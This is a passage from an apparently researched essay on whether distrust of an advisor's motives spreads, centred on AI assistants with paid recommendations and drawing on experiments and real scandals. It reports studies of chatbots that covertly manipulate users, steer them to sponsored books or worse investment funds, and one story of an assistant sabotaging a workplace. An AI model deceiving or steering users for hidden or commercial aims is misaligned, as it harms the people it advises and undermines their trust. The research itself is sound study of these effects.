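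The random order of the tasks offers a better test, because it decided which performance each person had just seen, whatever their personality. People who came from a task in which the AI was right 90% of the time, instead of 30%, started the next one about 5 points higher. Going by the link that the researchers found between belief and choice, 5 points would change about 2 decisions in 100 at most. (Each job always had the same accuracy, so part of the 5 points may come from the kind of task people had just done.)

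The effect was small partly because people changed their estimates within each task only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. After an AI failed at grammar seven times out of ten, they still trusted it more than they should have, so they had less distrust to carry over.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete fresh start on each task as the rational standard, which is debatable because the same AI did all three tasks. If a user thinks that a system good at one task is more likely to be good at another, some carry-over is sensible, and how much depends on how strongly those abilities are correlated in real systems. A carry-over of three percentage points in every ten may be too much for grammar and pictures, but the experiment can't show whether it is, since the researchers chose the accuracy levels themselves.

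Users may also misjudge which failures are informative. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes experiments in which people assumed that an AI would struggle with the same tasks people do. When it failed at a task that is easy for people, they lowered their expectations too far, even though an AI can fail at such a task and still perform well overall. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, users drew strong conclusions from features of its answers that carried little information.

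Biswas and colleagues varied how accurate the AI was, not whose interests it served, which is the main limitation in applying their results to the woman with the mattress. Their participants could see each mistake and had no reason to think that anyone gained from it. Doubts about honesty might spread further than doubts about accuracy, because people are more likely to see ability than integrity as specific to one subject. But they might also spread less, because it's easy to tell which advice a mattress company's payment might affect and hard to guess what else a system will fail at when it fails at grammar.

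### One assistant and all the others

Distrust spreads most widely when it reaches advisors who did nothing to cause it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies of this effect, with 3,724 participants, in the context of government, where algorithms help to allocate benefits and monitor risks. When people learned that one algorithm had failed, they expected other algorithms to fail too, and they generalised more than they did after a failure by a human official. Longoni and colleagues traced the difference to people seeing algorithms as more alike than humans are.

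This complicates the asymmetry between lies and mistakes, because participants treated an algorithm's mistake as evidence about algorithms in general, while a human official's mistake may reveal little even about that official's other work. Biswas and colleagues describe a similar "one bad apple" result by Benjamin Richardson and colleagues, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

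Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied misconduct rather than mistakes. In the first of two experiments, 720 people read about a workplace assistant that was either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant installed ordinary software and carried on working. In the other, it deliberately installed malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got the blame for poor work. Participants then rated how ready this assistant, and such assistants in general, would be to behave badly in other ways, such as breaking the law.

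In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and 684 people answered questions about AIs in general and humans in general. The table shows the average ratings after ordinary behaviour and after the sabotage, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher numbers mean a greater readiness to behave badly.

| The assistant | Rating of the assistant | Group | Rating of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
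| Unnamed chatbot | 2.63 → 4.53 | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 → 3.93 |
| Unnamed person | 2.67 → 5.30 | Human assistants | 2.67 → 3.49 |
| AI called Ezal | 2.38 → 5.17 | AIs in general | 2.51 → 3.61 |
| Person called Ezal | 2.70 → 5.58 | Humans in general | 4.05 → 4.15 |

Sabotage by one chatbot worsened the rating of all chatbots by about three fifths as much as it worsened that chatbot's own. Sabotage by one human assistant also worsened the rating of human assistants as a group, by a somewhat smaller amount, but the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance. The difference was clear in the second experiment, where one AI's conduct damaged the standing of all AIs but one person's conduct did not affect the standing of people in general.

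Manoli and colleagues suggest, like Longoni and colleagues, that people see AIs as a more uniform group. They add that people have little experience of AI and so have no settled view that a single case could contradict. The ratings fit the second explanation. Participants already gave humans a middling score of about 4 after reading about an ordinary day at the office, presumably because they had met plenty of humans, so they learned little from reading about another saboteur.

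It is sometimes reasonable to judge one AI by another. Two assistants with different names may run on the same model, and models from different companies are often built in similar ways. In those cases, a flaw in one assistant is better evidence about another than one clerk's error is about a colleague. But this reasoning applies to flaws in the technology. Advertising contracts are made by individual companies, and a rival company may have none. Whether one assistant's sponsorship is a good reason to distrust all the others therefore depends on how common the practice is.

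These experiments also used a much worse offence than a paid recommendation. Ezal deliberately wrecked a workplace, and no company gained from it. The ratings were moral judgements by people who had only read a short story about the assistant. They never had to decide whether to take advice from it or any other assistant. A user might come to think AIs are more capable of misconduct and still ask one for advice about her back.

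### An assistant with a hidden aim

In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people did talk to a dishonest assistant and receive its advice. Another 238 participants talked to the same assistant but saw labels on its replies. After the third reply, they saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and anyone who opened the reply could see the tactic highlighted and read which hidden aim it might serve. The labels were accurate because they came from the assistant's private plan, which an ordinary user could not see.

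The labels reduced the immediate shift towards the harmful belief. On a scale of 0 to 100, people without labels moved 15.3 points towards it, and people with them moved 3.3. Most of those without labels seem to have suspected little, since they rated the assistant's good intentions at an average of 5.02 out of 7. That fits the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which people were poor at detecting steering.

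Labels lowered opinions of the assistant's honesty more than of its skill. The average rating for being ethical was 4.59 without labels and 2.81 with them, a standardised difference of −0.85 (0.85 times the typical spread between individual ratings). The average rating for being capable was 5.09 without labels and 4.09 with them, a standardised difference of −0.52. Ratings for sincerity and reliability fell nearly as much as the rating for ethics.

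Smith and colleagues take this to mean that participants did not necessarily see the assistant as less competent, only as less trustworthy in how it used that competence. But its competence rating fell by a full point on a seven-point scale, which is substantial. In the experiment on doctors' payments by Hwong and colleagues, competence ratings did not change. In the assistant experiment, participants' dislike of the assistant may have lowered their ratings of its skill. They also had better grounds for marking it down, because they had seen its advice, which was bad, whereas a patient looking at a list of payments has no advice to judge.

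People's distrust was narrower in the conversation than their ratings suggest. The researchers sorted all 1,927 messages from people who saw on-screen labels warning them about hidden aims. About 40% of the messages offered no resistance. Another 28% argued with the content of the assistant's advice, for instance by asking for evidence or explaining why it didn't suit them, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. Despite the warning, most people who resisted still judged the assistant's claims one at a time.

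The same conversations could have tested local discounting directly. Each of the assistant's replies used at most one tactic, and only replies with a tactic carried a tag. A person might have doubted only the manipulative replies or everything the assistant said. Smith and colleagues asked about the advice as a whole, so their ratings can't distinguish between these reactions.

Participants rated AI assistants in general on a scale from 1 to 7, before the conversation and again after learning of the hidden aim.

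| AI assistants in general | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| Are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| Have their users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

Every average fell, though the smallest drop, from 4.60 to 4.54, could easily be chance. Belief in AI assistants' honesty fell by about half a point in both groups, more than belief in their competence. This is the pattern we would expect from Reeder and Brewer's argument, extended here from one dishonest assistant to the rest.

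The experiment by Smith and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that meeting one manipulative assistant makes people distrust all assistants, because no participant talked to an honest one. Participants had just spent half an hour on a study of AI, and the researchers had told them that an AI had tried to manipulate them. They answered the same four questions before and after that announcement, which strongly hinted at how their answers should change. About a quarter of those who saw labels had also chosen to talk about AI itself, for example about its use in mental health support, so the conversation may have changed their opinion of AI directly.

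The comparison between the two groups is sounder, because people were randomly assigned to see the labels or not, and everyone heard the same explanation at the end. Labels made a reliable difference on only one of the four questions. People who saw labels pointing out the manipulation, reply by reply, lost more faith that AI assistants have their users' interests at heart (a fall of 0.43 points, against 0.06 for those who saw no labels). This is fair evidence that exposing one assistant can lower trust in others, at least trust that they are on the user's side. A tool built to protect people from one bad assistant may therefore also reduce their trust in good ones.

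Neither group learned of a sponsor or a commission. Researchers built the assistant to do harm, which is a worse aim than most advertising has, so participants may reasonably have thought that they should not judge the assistants they use at home by it.

### When the motive is commercial

Experiments on advertising in AI assistants have found smaller effects. For *Monetizing the Conversation*, Zhuang, Chen and Wan (2026) ran two online experiments in which they added text and image advertisements to a chatbot, placing them above, below or beside the conversation, or within the flow of the answer. The advertisements did not lower users' trust in the chatbot or their satisfaction with it.

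This seems to contradict the earlier experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which people found a chatbot less trustworthy when it disclosed its advertising, but the two results may be compatible. A notice that the answer itself contains advertising gives people a reason to doubt the answer, whereas an advertisement in a sidebar shows only that the company sells space on the screen, which people are used to from websites. Zhuang and colleagues also found that people seldom recognised the advertisements placed within the answer, though they remembered the brands at some level, and people can't lose trust because of advertisements they haven't noticed.

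If that explanation is right, users in these experiments distinguished fairly well between advertising that could affect the answer and advertising that could not, whenever they saw it. But the finding of no difference is weak evidence for this, because the researchers may have missed a small drop in trust, and a single session gives people no time to tire of the advertisements or read about them in the news.

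Other researchers have drawn attention to the profit motive itself. Matthew Farmer and Dustin Harding, in a 2026 paper called *Artificial Persuasion*, compared recommendations from AI and human sellers. As Tannenbaum summarises their result, explicit signs of a profit motive can make people willing to pay less for a product that an AI recommends, relative to one that a human recommends. Tannenbaum also points to work by Adelle Yang and colleagues on the commercial penalty that an automated seller pays when people think it pursues profit and nothing else. (The company Tannenbaum writes for has commercial ties to an AI sales agent, so this summary has an interest of its own, though the result hardly flatters such agents.)

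People may judge the AI more harshly because they assume that a human seller has motives other than the sale, such as pride in the work or sympathy for the customer. They can't assume that as easily of an AI built to sell. Willingness to pay for the recommended product can show at most that people discount the advice about that product, not whether they also distrust the advisor's other claims.

Sometimes people don't discount even the conflicted advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as persuasive when the researchers presented it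 as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers paid for steering people also succeeded, but significantly less often.

In the coin-jar experiments, clients who read about a conflict discounted the advice, though not by enough. These investors ignored a disclosed interest even though one fund was plainly better and they could have checked the advice themselves. Perhaps they took the bank's name as a sign of expertise, much as readers took the blogger's disclosure in the work of Sah, Malaviya and Thompson. Whatever the reason, they didn't distrust the advice, so there was no distrust to spread. A company that fears advertising will make users distrust everything its assistant says may have the opposite problem with some users, who trust even the advertising.

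### The untested combination

The table sorts these results by how far the distrust spread and by what triggered it. It also includes a few earlier findings on human advisors where they fill a gap.

| Width of distrust | After errors | After deceit or a hidden aim | After signs of a commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item itself | People saw that it was wrong | Lower ratings of the same advice (Smith and colleagues) | Lower willingness to pay (Farmer and Harding); no discount (Greubel and colleagues) |
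| The same topic | Lower expectations, but by half as much as warranted (Biswas and colleagues) | Less belief in the seller's later advertisements (Darke and Ritchie) | Too small a discount in the coin-jar experiments |
| Everything the advisor says | A small carry-over to other tasks (Biswas and colleagues) | Lower ratings of honesty and ability, with no advice on another subject (Smith and colleagues) | Mixed effects on overall trust (Zhuang and colleagues; Tang and colleagues), with no advice on another subject |
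| All advisors of the kind | Wider spread among algorithms than among people (Longoni and colleagues) | Lower moral ratings of AIs (Manoli and colleagues); less belief in other sellers (Darke and Ritchie) | Little or none among doctors; no test with AI |

Researchers have measured whether signs of a commercial interest lower people's overall trust in an assistant, but none of these experiments gave people advice on a subject that interest could not affect and then checked whether they took it.

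The experiments in the neighbouring cells give some idea of what such an experiment might find. Suppose news of a mattress deal lowered a user's belief in an assistant's shopping advice by 30 points out of 100. If distrust of motives carried over as much as beliefs about accuracy did in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, her belief in its medical advice would fall by between 1 and 13 points, depending on which of their estimates is used. The asymmetry between lies and mistakes suggests a larger fall, but the obvious difference between mattresses and medicine suggests a smaller one, as does the indifference of the investors who trusted the bank's chatbot.

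An experiment could easily miss an effect near the lower end of that range. If people's answers varied as much as the beliefs Smith and colleagues recorded before their conversations, an experimenter would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall of 4 points.

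## Scandals and disclosure laws as natural experiments

A scandal or a new disclosure law can reach millions of people, who keep making real decisions about their doctors, their savings and their children. Researchers who study these events can sometimes detect effects too small to show up in an experiment with a few hundred people. They can also track distrust for years, whereas most experiments on advice last a single session.

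Researchers can't assign scandals at random, so they often use difference-in-differences. They measure how much people strongly affected by an event changed, subtract how much similar but barely affected people changed over the same period, and attribute the difference to the event. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

### A law that published doctors' payments

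In September 2014, the US government began publishing records of the money and gifts that doctors receive from drug and device companies, in a database called Open Payments. Supporters of the disclosure law expected it to strengthen trust in doctors. For *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, Kanter and colleagues surveyed the same people around the time of the first release and again two years later. They focused on 1,388 adults who named the same doctor both times. The comparison group was the 144 respondents who lived in Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont, where such payments had already been published.

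Respondents rated their agreement with five statements about their own doctor, for example that the doctor was very thorough. Their answers added up to a score between 5 and 25, which averaged 20.5 at the start. Where the information was new, the score fell by 0.56 points, or 2.7%, relative to the comparison states. Trust in the medical profession, measured on a similar scale, began much lower, at about 15, and fell by 0.35 points.

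Only about 3% of respondents knew whether their doctor had taken any payments, so most can't have been reacting to their own doctor's record. In Stanford Health Policy's *An unintended consequence of Open Payments database*, Michelle Mello, one of the researchers, describes the loss of trust as reputational damage that spilled over to the one-third of doctors who take no industry money. The spillover is an inference from how few patients knew about their doctor's payments. The researchers did not compare the patients of paid and unpaid doctors, so they can't say whether both groups lost the same amount of trust.

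Even patients whose doctors took nothing could reasonably lose some trust. A patient who learns that two-thirds of doctors accept payments, and can't tell whether hers does, has grounds to trust her doctor slightly less until she finds out. The few respondents who knew that their doctor had taken no money scored 1.56 points higher than those who didn't know either way. That fits this reasoning, although people who know such things may just be closer to their doctors.

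Kanter and colleagues suggest that news coverage caused the fall in trust. Reporters described payments as pervasive and focused on the minority of doctors who received very large sums, while the median payment in 2015 was $201 a year. But the survey did not measure what news respondents had read or watched, and national news also reached the three comparison states. The explanation works only if the coverage had less effect in those states, perhaps because people there had already heard about the payments.

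The small comparison group is a bigger problem. The reported margin of error puts the fall between 0.32 and 0.79 points, which is surprisingly precise. In the first survey, the average score of the 144 people in that group was uncertain by about 0.6 points either way. Asking the same people twice helps, but such a narrow margin would require them to give nearly identical answers two years apart. The researchers' method of allowing for differences between states also tends to understate the uncertainty when one side of the comparison has only three states. A small fall is still the best guess, but the true figure could be close to zero.

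The result also seems to conflict with the randomized experiment by Hwong and colleagues, in which seeing one doctor's payments did not change trust in the profession. This is possibly because one doctor's record reveals little about other doctors, whereas a news story about how common payments are applies to all of them.

Open Payments is the most similar of these cases to advertising in an AI assistant, because the payments were legal and mostly routine. If people react to AI companies as they seem to have reacted to doctors, reports of paid recommendations could slightly lower trust in assistants without advertising. The comparison is loose because most patients have chosen and met their doctor, which may have limited the loss of trust.

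### Savers who had never dealt with Madoff

Bernard Madoff's investment firm collapsed in December 2008, when it emerged that he had been paying existing clients with money from new ones. Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018), in *Trust Busting*, used a court list of his victims' addresses to study how their neighbours reacted. They removed every advisory firm known to have invested with Madoff, which left 3,951 firms that had played no part in the fraud.

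Firms with offices near victims lost about 6.7% of the money they managed, relative to firms elsewhere. Bank deposits rose by about 4% more in postal districts where a victim lived than in similar districts without one. About 2.7% of all firms, including some uninvolved in the fraud, closed in the next two years. The risk of closing was over 40% higher for firms whose clients were one standard deviation (a typical difference between firms) more exposed to the fraud.

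Gurun and colleagues estimate that clients withdrew $363 billion because of the scandal, while later estimates of the victims' own losses ranged from $10 billion to $17 billion. The $363 billion figure is less certain than the percentages because it comes from applying the average effect across firms to all the money they managed. A few very large firms, where the effect may have differed, held much of that money.

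The financial crisis was at its worst in the same months, so people near Madoff's victims might have moved their savings anyway. The researchers found much the same result when they compared areas whose residents were similar in age, wealth and religion. They also found that the communities near victims had not behaved unusually in the years before the fraud came to light.

Clients distinguished between advisers, but not always by the most useful signs. They withdrew more from firms that ran private funds, as Madoff had, than from firms that managed the savings of individuals. Firms that also offered financial planning avoided about three-quarters of the losses, perhaps because their clients knew them better. The most useful sign of the risk of theft is whether the adviser holds clients' money directly, since stealing is much harder otherwise. Yet firms that held it did not lose reliably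 more than firms that didn't. Gurun and colleagues suggest that clients may not have understood why this mattered.

Distrust seems to have spread mainly between people who knew each other. Many of the victims were Jewish, because Madoff had looked for clients in that community, and withdrawals were concentrated in states with both many victims and a large Jewish population. The rise in bank deposits also faded within about ten miles of the nearest victim, whereas news reports would have reached a much wider area.

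The money had not returned within four years. Stoffman told Newswise that the researchers could see only the total movement of money, not what each person moved. A fall of 6.7% could therefore mean that a few clients moved all their money or that many moved a little.

This reaction was at least partly reasonable. Madoff had once chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange, and regulators had missed his fraud despite several warnings. Anyone who had relied on those regulators to catch fraud now had reason to reconsider how much to trust any adviser in the country.

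### A vaccination campaign run by spies

Vaccines are credence goods as well, because parents whose child stays healthy can't tell whether the vaccine was the reason. In 2011, the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It hired a local doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover for collecting DNA from children in the compound. A British newspaper exposed the scheme that July. The Pakistani Taliban then used the story to support an older claim that vaccines were a plot to sterilise Muslims.

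Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (*In Vaccines We Trust?*, 2021) compared young children born before and after the news, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. They expected parents in districts with more support to hear the Taliban's claims more often and believe them more readily.

For every standard deviation of extra support for Islamist parties, the share of children with a first dose of polio vaccine fell by 5.8 percentage points, against an average of 42%. The shares for measles and for DPT (a combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus) each fell by 5.4 points. These are relative falls of 12% to 20%. Where these parties had little support, vaccination rates were similar before and after the news.

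As far as anyone knows, the CIA's doctor gave children a safe vaccine against hepatitis B. Yet parents turned away from other vaccines, and apparently from doctors too. In districts with more support for Islamists, parents of sick children became less likely to consult a doctor and more likely to try someone such as a spiritualist or homeopath. Use of traditional birth attendants also rose. Polio cases rose by about 0.8 per district for each standard deviation of support, nearly doubling the average.

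A vaccine shortage is an unlikely explanation. Official records show that vaccination drives did not become rarer in these districts than elsewhere, and the campaign of violence against health workers began only as the study period was ending.

The damage seems to have been partly reversible, because the fall was smaller among children born after mid-2012. By then, vaccinators had begun to involve religious leaders who endorsed the vaccines. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think this may have helped, but parents may also have been forgetting the scandal.

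### Weak vaccine sold elsewhere

In July 2018, news broke that two Chinese manufacturers had distributed about 900,000 substandard doses of DPT vaccine. The doses were ineffective rather than harmful and had gone to only four regions, but rumours that they were toxic spread widely on social media. *Differential impacts of vaccine scandal by ethnic and socioeconomic factors* (Luan, Qi and colleagues, 2023) studied Sichuan, a province of more than 80 million people that had received none of the substandard doses.

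Researchers compared monthly DPT vaccinations with hepatitis B vaccinations, which the scandal did not involve, across 183 counties and city districts. DPT vaccinations fell by 14%, or about 223 a month in the average county. Neither of the companies involved in the scandal had made the vaccine that parents were refusing or delaying.

This comparison works for studying local discounting but would hide global distrust. If parents had also begun to avoid the hepatitis B vaccine, the method would have subtracted that part of their reaction. Luan and colleagues acknowledge this and treat 14% as a lower limit. The figure shows that distrust spread from two makers of one vaccine to its other makers, but not whether it spread to other vaccines.

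The fall was 24.5% in counties where most people belong to ethnic minorities and 10.1% in the rest. It was about twice as large in poorer counties as in richer ones. People in richer cities searched online for news of the scandal more often, so they may have been more likely to learn that the bad doses had never reached Sichuan. But the search figures cover whole cities, so they don't show whether the parents who searched were the ones who had their children vaccinated.

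Earlier studies that Luan and colleagues cite found the opposite pattern in Britain and the United States, where more educated parents reacted more strongly to the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Looking for information may narrow or widen people's distrust, depending on what they find.

### Distrust that spread through schools

In 2016, the Philippines began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new vaccine against dengue fever. In late 2017 its maker, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in children who had never had the disease. A newly elected government suspended the programme, and some officials blamed children's deaths on the previous government's corruption. A blogger called the vaccine genocide in a post that spread widely on Facebook, and a government legal office investigated one death with a televised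 autopsy.

In *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery*, Reñosa, Wachinger and colleagues (2022) asked 19 policymakers how the Dengvaxia scare had affected other health programmes. The policymakers said that parents had begun to refuse measles vaccine, fearing that it was Dengvaxia in disguise. Parents also refused deworming medicine and iron supplements offered by schools. According to one policymaker, the share of children who took the deworming medicine fell from 63% to 32%.

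The policymakers had noticed refusals mainly where health workers gave vaccines in schools or through community campaigns, and they did not think that parents had turned against all vaccines. Parents were especially angry with teachers and the education department, although the health department had introduced Dengvaxia. The deworming medicine had nothing to do with dengue, but it reached children through the same schools.

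Of these cases, this one most resembles the problem of the woman with the mattress, because people who distrusted one thing went on to reject unrelated help from the same source. But it has the weakest evidence. Reñosa and colleagues relied on what officials remembered about three years later and had no comparison group. The officials had their own reasons to blame journalists and politicians, and most of the research team worked for a government institute that had taken part in an earlier trial of the vaccine.

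### How the cases compare

| Event | Response | How long it lasted | Who reacted most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Payments | Trust in one's own doctor down 2.7% | Measured once, after two years | Possibly people in the Midwest |
| Madoff's fraud | Money with uninvolved advisers down 6.7% near victims | No return after up to four years | Communities where he had found clients |
| CIA campaign in Pakistan | Vaccination down 12–20% per standard deviation of Islamist support | Weaker for children born after mid-2012 | Districts that supported Islamist parties, and parents of girls |
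| Weak vaccine in China | DPT vaccinations down 14% | At least five months, when the data end | Poorer and minority counties |
| Dengvaxia | Deworming coverage halved, according to one official | Still a concern in 2020 | Parents offered help through schools or campaigns |

Only Open Payments was about an ordinary conflict of interest. The Chinese manufacturers presumably had a commercial motive, but the complaint was that their vaccine didn't work. Madoff also wanted money, but he stole it instead of earning it by steering clients towards a particular investment. The CIA wanted intelligence. In the Philippines, people accused officials of corruption, but by 2022 none of the original charges had led to a conviction, and Sanofi had reported the danger itself, at some cost to its sales.

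The purely commercial conflict had the smallest effect, but this may partly reflect how the researchers measured it. A patient can trust her doctor slightly less and still take every pill he prescribes, while a missed vaccination is a decision with consequences. The Pakistani figure also depends on how much districts differ in Islamist support. The gap in vaccination widened by 23% to 39% between districts near the top and bottom of that range.

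What people could learn afterwards may partly explain why distrust lasted longer in one case than in the other. Savers who moved their money to a bank got no further evidence about the adviser they had left, while vaccinators kept coming to Pakistani parents' doors, some now with religious endorsements. This is speculation, since the two events differ in many other ways.

### Motive, fear and attention

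These events all cast doubt on someone's motives and made the news, and most also raised fears of harm. People could have changed their behaviour for any of these reasons. Difference-in-differences can estimate the combined effect but not how much each reason contributed.

In the Pakistani study, vaccination against polio and DPT fell by about 3 percentage points more among girls than among boys. Parents who merely suspected vaccinators of spying had no obvious reason to treat daughters differently, but the Taliban had spread rumours that the vaccine would sterilise girls in particular. At least some parents therefore seem to have feared the vaccine itself. Similarly, parents in Sichuan who believed that the vaccine was toxic had reason to avoid it whatever they thought of the companies' motives.

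Madoff's case is similarly ambiguous. Gurun and colleagues point out that savers may just have raised their estimate of the risk of theft. They reasonably consider the distinction unimportant for explaining where money goes, but it matters for advice. The data would show the same withdrawal whether a client moved her savings to a bank because she now thinks theft is more common or because she has decided that advisers are dishonest. In the first case she may still trust her adviser's opinion on pensions, but in the second she would probably ignore it.

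The attention a scandal gets may matter as much as the facts. Brazil, Mexico, El Salvador and Costa Rica had also introduced Dengvaxia, and the company reported the same risk there, but none had a comparable outcry. Reñosa and colleagues attribute the difference to Philippine politics and to how social and traditional media handled the story. The countries differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

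In Pakistan, mainstream news outlets covered the CIA scheme well and generally supported vaccination. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that vaccination fell most where many people got their news from religious leaders, relatives or gatherings. What people heard about the scheme from those they trusted may have mattered more than the fact that it happened. But the survey of news habits took place two years after the scheme was exposed, so the scandal itself may have changed whom people listened to.

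Open Payments comes closest to isolating suspicion of motive, because the database listed payments, not injuries. Even so, patients may have worried about unnecessary drugs, and the researchers still attribute the effect mainly to news coverage. A report that an AI company had sold product recommendations might have a similarly small effect. If the report also described someone hospitalized because of a paid recommendation, the Chinese scandal would be a better guide, and it would be hard to tell from users' reactions how much they minded the payment.

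## Whether safety warnings lose force too

Doubt about an advisor's paid recommendations does the most harm if it spreads to safety warnings. Whether it should spread depends on who gains from the warning.

### Who gains from a warning

| Effect on the company | Everyday example | What the motive does |
|---|---|---|
| Loses a sale | A man asks about a sponsored ladder, and the assistant tells him it won't safely hold his weight | Gives the company a reason to leave the warning out |
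| Gains nothing | A woman asks how to clean her bath, and the assistant tells her never to mix bleach with vinegar | Pulls in neither direction |
| Makes a sale | A father asks about an old car seat, and the assistant says it may be unsafe and links to a sponsor's new one | Gives the company a reason to exaggerate |
| Avoids liability | Someone asks how to stretch a stiff neck, and the assistant tells them to see a doctor before any exercise | Gives the company a reason to warn everyone |

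The man with the ladder has the best reason to believe the warning he gets, because the company would have earned more by not giving it. The father has the least reason to believe his, although old car seats can be unsafe. Chatbots have already used warnings to sell. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, they attached caveats to unsponsored books.

Warnings against liability are usually true, but they carry little information. Suppose a missing warning costs the company $10,000 on average whenever someone comes to harm, while adding a needless one costs it 10 cents in irritated customers. The company then profits from warning whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 100,000. If its assistant tells people to see a doctor in 95% of serious cases and 80% of trivial ones, and 5% of cases are serious, the advice raises the chance that a case is serious only from 5% to about 6%.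 Users who hear it every day may stop reading warnings altogether, including the one about bleach. (The fear of lawsuits has a good side too, since it gives the company a reason not to forget the bleach.)

The same sentence can also belong in different rows of the table. The row for the warning about ibuprofen and warfarin, for example, depends on which painkiller maker advertises on the assistant. The woman with the bad back seldom knows which maker that is, so she may trust the warning too much or too little.

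### Speakers who argue against their own interest

In the economists' models, a careful listener gives full weight to a warning that a biased advisor would never give. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether ordinary people reason similarly.

In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams asked students to read an argument about how much power the courts should have. Some students thought it came from a criminal, others from a prosecutor. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him, but roughly as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the experiment to illustrate that people put more trust in a speaker who has nothing to gain.

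A listener can suspect bias for more than one reason, and Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated two of them in 1978. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change slowly and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers described the dispute so that participants began with no firm opinion. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of protecting the river.

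Some participants learned about the lawyer's past, and others learned who was in the audience.

| What participants learned | Did it make the speech predictable? | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer had ties to environmental interests | Yes | Thought him sincere but one-sided, and were less persuaded |
| The lawyer had ties to industry | No | Were more persuaded |
| The audience was environmentalists and tourism businesses | Yes | Thought him insincere, and were less persuaded |
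| The audience was the company's workers | No | Were more persuaded |

Wood explains the results with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. If a speaker's background or audience could explain what they say, listeners have less reason to attribute it to the facts, so they discount it. If the speaker's background or audience favored saying the opposite, listeners infer that the facts were strong enough to outweigh that influence, so they give the statement extra weight. This reasoning is close to Bayes' rule, although the participants did not calculate probabilities.

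The lawyer with environmental ties lost influence even though participants believed he meant what he said. They suspected what Wood calls a knowledge bias, meaning that his past had distorted his view of the facts. When the audience was friendly, they suspected a reporting bias, meaning that the speaker knew the facts but wouldn't say them. An AI assistant could have either problem. A company might train it on a sponsor's promotional literature, so that it lacks the facts about a danger, or instruct it to leave those facts out. Proof that nobody told the assistant to hide anything would rule out only the reporting bias.

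Listeners do not always respond this way. Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who said what participants expected lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as a speaker they knew nothing about. Wood suspects that some experimenters failed to create the expectation, since few of them checked. Wood also argues that a surprising position can be too far from the listener's own. She may then refuse to believe that the facts led the speaker to it and look for some other motive. Someone who has taken ibuprofen for years without trouble might react this way to a blunt warning, even from a company that sells it.

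These listeners could recognize the speaker's interest more easily than a user of an AI assistant can. Anyone can see why a criminal would like weaker courts, but few people know which painkiller maker has a contract with which chatbot. A user who doesn't know that a warning cost the company money can't trust the warning more for that reason. The man with the ladder can, if the word "Sponsored" appears beside the product the assistant is advising him against. Labels may therefore increase trust in warnings but not in recommendations, though this is an inference from experiments about politics and crime.

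### How fast trust goes and how slowly it returns

Research on nuclear power suggests that a company would be slow to win back trust by giving good warnings. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) found that bad news about a nuclear plant lowered people's trust much more than good news raised it, and concluded that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He saw the public's distrust as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by social and technological changes that steadily destroy trust, rather than as a product of ignorance or irrationality.

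Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same imbalance when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Two surveys reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) gave evidence that people's response to news depends both on whether it is good or bad and on how much they already trust the industry concerned. A loyal user may dismiss a story about paid recommendations that confirms a sceptic's existing view.

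Warnings are a particularly poor way to rebuild trust, because people who heed a good warning rarely find out that it was right. But if the assistant misses a dangerous interaction, the woman may end up in hospital, and her whole family will hear about it.

Distrust of a message can fade by itself. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students articles that seemed to come from trustworthy or untrustworthy publications. One article discussed whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription. At first the students discounted the articles from untrustworthy sources, but some weeks later their scepticism had faded as they began to separate the content from its source.

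This fading of distrust helps some warnings more than others. Advice about years of heavy drinking or too much sun can still sink in after the listener has forgotten where she heard it, but a warning about a pill she is about to take has to work while she still remembers that the assistant sells mattresses. The fading also doesn't help her judge which claims to trust, because a sponsor's exaggerations regain credibility along with the sound advice.

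### Parents who dismissed safety research

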